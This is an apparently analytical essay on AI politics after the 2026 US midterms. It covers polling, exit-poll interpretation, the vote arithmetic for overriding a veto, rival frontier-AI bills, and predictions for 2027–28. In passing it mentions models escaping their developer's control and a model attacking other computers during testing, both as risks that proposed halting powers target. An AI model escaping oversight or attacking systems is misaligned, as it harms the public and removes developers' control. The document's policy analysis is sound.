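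Support for regulation was also broad. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, wants Congress to slow AI down, but Gallup found much the same in spring 2025. Hendrix notes that in the 2026 Annenberg survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. An October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, cited in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), found that 57 percent thought AI was bad for society and 42 percent good.

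These polls suggest that a majority already supported regulation before the incidents of 2026, but the pollsters asked different questions, so their figures don't form a trend.

AI's salience was much lower. When Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and 2024 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone said AI. Even in 2026, it was in the lower half of Blue Rose Research's list of issues. Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centers in a Marquette poll but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

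### What the exit poll measured

The exit poll gave the first sign that AI had begun to influence votes. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC's version of the poll, 23 percent of voters called AI crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called it a major factor. Politicians and law firms have since quoted the combined figure of 56 percent. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

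But it is unclear what the 56 percent had in mind, because outlets describe the question differently. Some say it was about "AI and data centers", Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centers, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers". If voters heard that last phrase, many may not have been thinking of AI models.

The polling firm SSRS ran the exit poll for a group of media organizations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026). CBS, CNN and NBC therefore probably used many of the same interviews, so the agreement between their published results isn't independent confirmation.

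Voters could also rate any number of issues as crucial or major. The table compares AI with other issues, using figures from Asianet Newsable, CBS News (2026), Nazzaro and Frazin, and Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*.

| Issue | Crucial or major factor, all voters | Crucial, Democratic House voters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | Nearly 90% | 59% |
| Government corruption | About 90% | 62% |
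| AI data centers | 56% | Under 30% |
| Immigration enforcement | Not reported | 28% |

Democratic voters cared about data centers roughly as much as immigration enforcement, which is a lot for an issue that hardly existed in 2024. They cared far more about prices and corruption. On a separate question, where voters chose the country's most important issue from six options, 39 percent picked the economy and 33 percent the state of democracy, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026). AI wasn't one of the options, so we don't know how many people would have picked it.

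The figures also allow a rough estimate for Republican voters. Scripps News reports that 88 percent of Democratic House voters would oppose a data center in their community, compared with 76 percent of all voters. Sunnucks's *Blue blowout* reports that Democrats made up 64 percent of those opponents and 65 percent of the voters who called AI and data centers a crucial or major issue. If "Democrats" means people who voted for Democratic candidates, then about 61 percent of other voters opposed a local data center and about 44 percent called the issue crucial or major. Republican legislators therefore can't dismiss these concerns as coming only from the other party's supporters.

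Worry about AI itself is even less partisan. Scripps News reports that 65 percent of Democratic House voters think AI will mostly hurt society, almost the same share as among all voters.

### Did AI change the result?

Voters can call an issue crucial without changing their vote because of it. Suppose that 560 of every 1,000 voters call AI a crucial or major factor, but only 30 switch from the Republican to the Democrat because of it. The Republican loses 30 votes and the Democrat gains 30, so the margin moves by 6 percentage points, which would decide many close races. But Wiblin puts the Democratic margin in Texas at 11 points, so about 55 of every 1,000 voters would have had to switch because of AI for it alone to account for that result.

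Voters had other reasons to reject Republicans. Nearly two-thirds blamed Trump for rising prices, according to Asianet Newsable, and CBS News found that most thought he was wrong to attack Iran. Adevărul reports that 44 percent voted partly to oppose him. Adam Kovacevich, the trade group head, told Nazzaro and Frazin that calling this an AI election was "just wish-casting".

TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) offers some evidence against him. Researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in August and found that opponents of data centers were more likely to favor Democratic candidates, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This still doesn't show which came first, since a voter who had already settled on a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centers.

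Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voters' backlash. That seems plausible, though the exit poll can't confirm it.

### How candidates used the issue

Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced a halt to new data center permits. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only" and promised a real moratorium. She beat him, and Democrats also won the state's open Senate seat. Brendan Steinhauser, whose group campaigns for AI safety, told Nazzaro and Frazin that Abbott might have done better by acting earlier and more firmly, but wouldn't claim Abbott would have won.

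In Ohio, Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted for supporting tax breaks for data center developers. The Republican Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". This warning is better evidence of how the issue affected the race than anything an advocacy group said after Brown won, because the committee was trying to get Husted re-elected.

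Miller and colleagues report that Democrats used similar messages in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel made his record on state AI law central to his campaign. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) cites the Democrats' surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd district as a sign of how data centers affected the midterms.

Republicans' main counterargument, the need to beat China, did badly. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to." If she is right, the rivalry explanation describes officials' fears much better than voters' fears.

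Local ballot measures give clearer evidence of public opinion on data centers, because voters could support one without voting for or against Trump's party. Nazzaro and Frazin count 41 measures to restrict construction, 21 of them in Ohio, and voters sided with the restrictions in all but one. Other trackers give slightly different totals. These results overstate national opposition to data centers, because measures mostly reach the ballot in places where opponents are already organized.

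### The votes a binding law would need

By December 1, Democrats had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They had flipped Republican seats in states as conservative as Kansas and South Carolina, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

A binding law on frontier developers could pass the House without any Republican votes. In the Senate, a minority can keep debate going indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end it. If Trump then vetoed the bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The table shows the case in which every member votes and all Democrats vote yes.

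| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 (9%) |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 of 173 (18%) |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 (25%) |

Winning over four Republican senators is achievable, but winning over eleven would be much harder. Wiblin lists Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among the Republicans who have pressed for action on AI, and suspects that many of their colleagues quietly agree. In the House, the FRONTIER Act started with three Republican sponsors, about a tenth of the Republican votes an override would need.

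Each Democratic defection would also require one more Republican vote. If 10 House Democrats and 2 Democratic senators opposed the bill, an override would need 41 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate.

Republicans could help override a veto without openly defying Trump. An override needs two-thirds of the members who vote, so if ten Republican senators stayed away, 60 votes would be enough, and only four Republicans would have to vote yes. Staying away doesn't help to end debate, which takes 60 votes however many senators turn up.

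The Democratic wave may have made the remaining Republicans harder to persuade. The Republicans who lost, including four House members from Pennsylvania, tended to hold competitive seats, so they had the most reason to worry about what the general public thought. Many of those who remain have safer seats and more to fear from a Trump-backed primary opponent.

Trump's intentions aren't entirely clear. Before the election he said that he would "become Mr. Veto" but that he and the Democrats would probably make deals at some point, NPR reports. Afterward he told Politico that he didn't want to spend two years vetoing everything, according to Long Beach Post's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026). He had been harsher on AI. In a post quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, he called himself "the Hoax Buster"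 for dismissing warnings about it. He later supported "moderate regulations", which could include a disclosure law but are much less likely to include a law that lets officials stop a model.

### Ways around a veto

Congress can attach AI provisions to a bill the president can't easily veto. Besides the annual defense bill, it has to pass 12 spending bills each year to keep the government running. Wiblin suggests using them to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. If the president vetoes a bill anyway, Congress can override him, as it did on January 1, 2021, after Trump vetoed a defense bill partly because it didn't repeal internet companies' legal protection for what their users post.

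Some narrow measures might attract two-thirds of both chambers anyway. Wiblin thinks Congress could require developers to protect their models from Chinese theft, and he sees signs of similar support for whistleblower protections, incident reporting and kill switches. Theft protection is the most likely to win that much support, since it appeals to legislators worried about China as well as those worried about AI. A kill switch restrains developers far more, and members may like it less once they see who would control it.

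The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees who oppose all regulation. That gives Democrats some influence over who runs the agencies, but agencies can enforce only the duties that laws impose.

Democratic committee chairs will be able to investigate without Trump's signature or Republican votes, by subpoenaing documents and calling executives to testify. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that Democrats would issue a large number of subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to examine the Nvidia chip sales, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI surveillance.

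Hearings could reveal much that companies have kept private. Wiblin would ask which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training, how much computing power they use, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. Like the FTC's demands, a subpoena wouldn't delay a company's next model. It would contribute to restraint mainly by giving legislators a better basis for a law and voters a reason to keep paying attention.

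### Committees, a caucus and competing bills

Democrats haven't agreed on who in Congress should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee to protect their authority. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer hasn't taken a position.

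The dispute matters because responsibility for AI is split among many House committees. Saxena reports that if Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had filed their June draft as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight of them. Opponents could have tried to stop it in each one. A select committee could handle AI policy in one place, but select committees often can't approve legislation. Lobbyists would also find it easier to concentrate on one committee than on eight.

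The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus will have less formal power, because a caucus can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the House floor. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran lead it, and more than two dozen House members have joined. They plan to help write bills and, when an AI system goes wrong, to use their contacts in industry and intelligence to work out quickly what happened. They could then offer colleagues an explanation that doesn't come from the company responsible.

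Beyer has also released an outline for AI legislation with Democrat Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Maloy had earlier introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

Other proposals differ widely in strength. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI development at the top of their agenda, Sunnucks reports.

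Anthropic has written a much narrower bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft under which a federal judge could halt a model at the Commerce Department's request. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override certain state laws. Charlie Bullock, the AI law specialist, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary order the halt.

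Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from sudden orders like the one Anthropic received in June, but getting that approval could take too long if a model were already spreading. Both bills would create a power to halt models that no federal safety statute now provides, so passing even the weaker one would go well beyond requiring disclosure.

The new Congress probably won't start with frontier AI. House Democrats have promised a 100-day agenda that begins with gas prices, grocery prices and health care, according to the Long Beach Post.

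States could act sooner because Trump can't veto their bills. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments. Democrats also won attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. California, New York and Illinois had Democratic governors when they passed their frontier laws, so the states Democrats newly control are likely candidates to copy those laws. The largest developers already have to comply in three states, so a fourth would add more by adopting something new, such as a state power to halt a model, than by repeating the same duties.

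### From electricity bills to frontier models

Voters who dislike AI companies want different things, and a government could satisfy most of them without restraining frontier development. James Mercer, a data center broker, told Sunnucks that he expects regulators to make data centers sign long power contracts and pay for their own grid upgrades. A company that did so could still train any model it liked. Help for workers who lose their jobs to AI wouldn't limit what a model can do either. Rules to protect children may change how companies design chatbots, but they usually apply to finished products, not to a model that attacks other computers during testing.

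When the TPM researchers asked people to explain their views on data centers, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Thirteen percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Most complaints were about local harm, which local rules could reduce.

Candidates showed the same pattern. Annie Andrews, the new Democratic senator from South Carolina, called for phone-free schools and more protection for children online. Valerie Foushee, who helps lead the House Democrats' AI commission, promised to regulate chatbots and to demand transparency and technical standards. Fewer politicians spoke about extreme risks. One was Georgia's Jon Ossoff, who in his victory speech accused "tech titans" of building bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction.

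Public anger about one harm can lead to a law that addresses a different one. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* (1906) to expose how Chicago's meatpackers treated their workers, but readers were more disturbed by what was in the meat. Within months, Congress passed a meat inspection law that did little for the workers. Legislators could similarly neglect frontier safety if they answer public anger about AI with cheaper electricity and age checks, then tell voters they have dealt with AI.

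Local anger can still help in less direct ways. Some legislators who won by opposing data centers will also vote on audits and suspension powers, and they now have less reason to want the industry's approval. CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good are also more likely to oppose a local data center, so the two concerns share at least some supporters. Legislators can also trade votes. A senator who mainly wants to protect children might accept frontier audits in the same bill to win votes from colleagues who care more about audits.

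The first demands are therefore more likely to bring mild restraints than strong ones. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Licensing and halting powers have no comparable support, and few voters have been asked about them.

Public attention may also fade. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs argued that the public often becomes alarmed about a problem, learns what solving it would require, and then loses interest. Monthly electricity bills could keep data centers in the news, but nothing similar reminds people of frontier risk between incidents. Wiblin expects that only another shock, at least as disturbing as the attack on Hugging Face, would change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override him. He wants people to draft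 good bills before such a shock, because he thinks an angry public might respond to it by demanding something as simple as a ban on superintelligence.

### What each explanation predicts for 2027 and 2028

The new Congress will produce votes, amendments and lists of sponsors that researchers can check against the explanations.

| Explanation | What should happen in 2027–28 | What would count against it |
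|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Costly duties disappear in committee, while disclosure survives | Audits and a power to halt models reach a final vote intact, although the largest firms oppose them |
| Electoral deterrence | Members avoid AI bills before their primaries and support them more freely afterward | Members who face voters in 2028 support restraint as often as those who don't |
| Growth dependence | Officials soften rules when AI shares or construction fall | A state that relies heavily on data centers keeps strict limits through a slump |
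| Rivalry | Congress approves chip controls and theft protection but rejects limits on American firms | Republicans back a power to halt models while China is catching up |

The lobbying explanation is easiest to check by comparing drafts. If a later draft replaced Trahan's suspension power with Anthropic's court procedure after private meetings, that would be good evidence of influence. The evidence would be weaker if judges or civil liberties groups had asked for the same change.

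Senate terms offer a way to test whether the prospect of an election deters senators from restraining AI developers. Senators who won full terms in November don't face voters again until 2032, while about a third of their colleagues must run in 2028. If legislators fear super PACs, the senators running in 2028 should sponsor fewer frontier AI bills than similar senators who just won full terms. But if members now fear voters more than AI money, as the former Biden adviser Alex Jacquez expects, the senators running in 2028 should support restraint more often.

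Texas will be the best test of the growth dependence explanation. About a quarter of the US data center capacity due to open by 2030 is planned there, according to an estimate cited by The Free Press Journal, and Hinojosa has promised an immediate statewide moratorium. Technology and data center shares fell sharply two days after the election, Sunnucks reports, which suggests that investors took such promises seriously. The explanation predicts that she will shorten the moratorium or add many exemptions once companies start to take projects elsewhere. If she keeps it intact, that would show that voters can outweigh investors on data centers. It would be weaker evidence about frontier models, because few voters have a local reason to oppose them.

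If the rivalry explanation is right, support for restraint among Republicans in Congress should fall after a Chinese developer releases a model that matches the best American ones, and rise if the two governments agree on limits that each can verify. If the same members keep opposing restraint however large America's lead becomes, fear of China isn't the reason they oppose it.

A veto would let researchers compare two votes on the same bill. A Republican who votes for the bill the first time evidently doesn't worry enough about lobbyists, super PACs, growth or China to oppose it. If she then votes to uphold Trump's veto, the most likely reason is that she fears him or his supporters, a pressure none of the four explanations covers.
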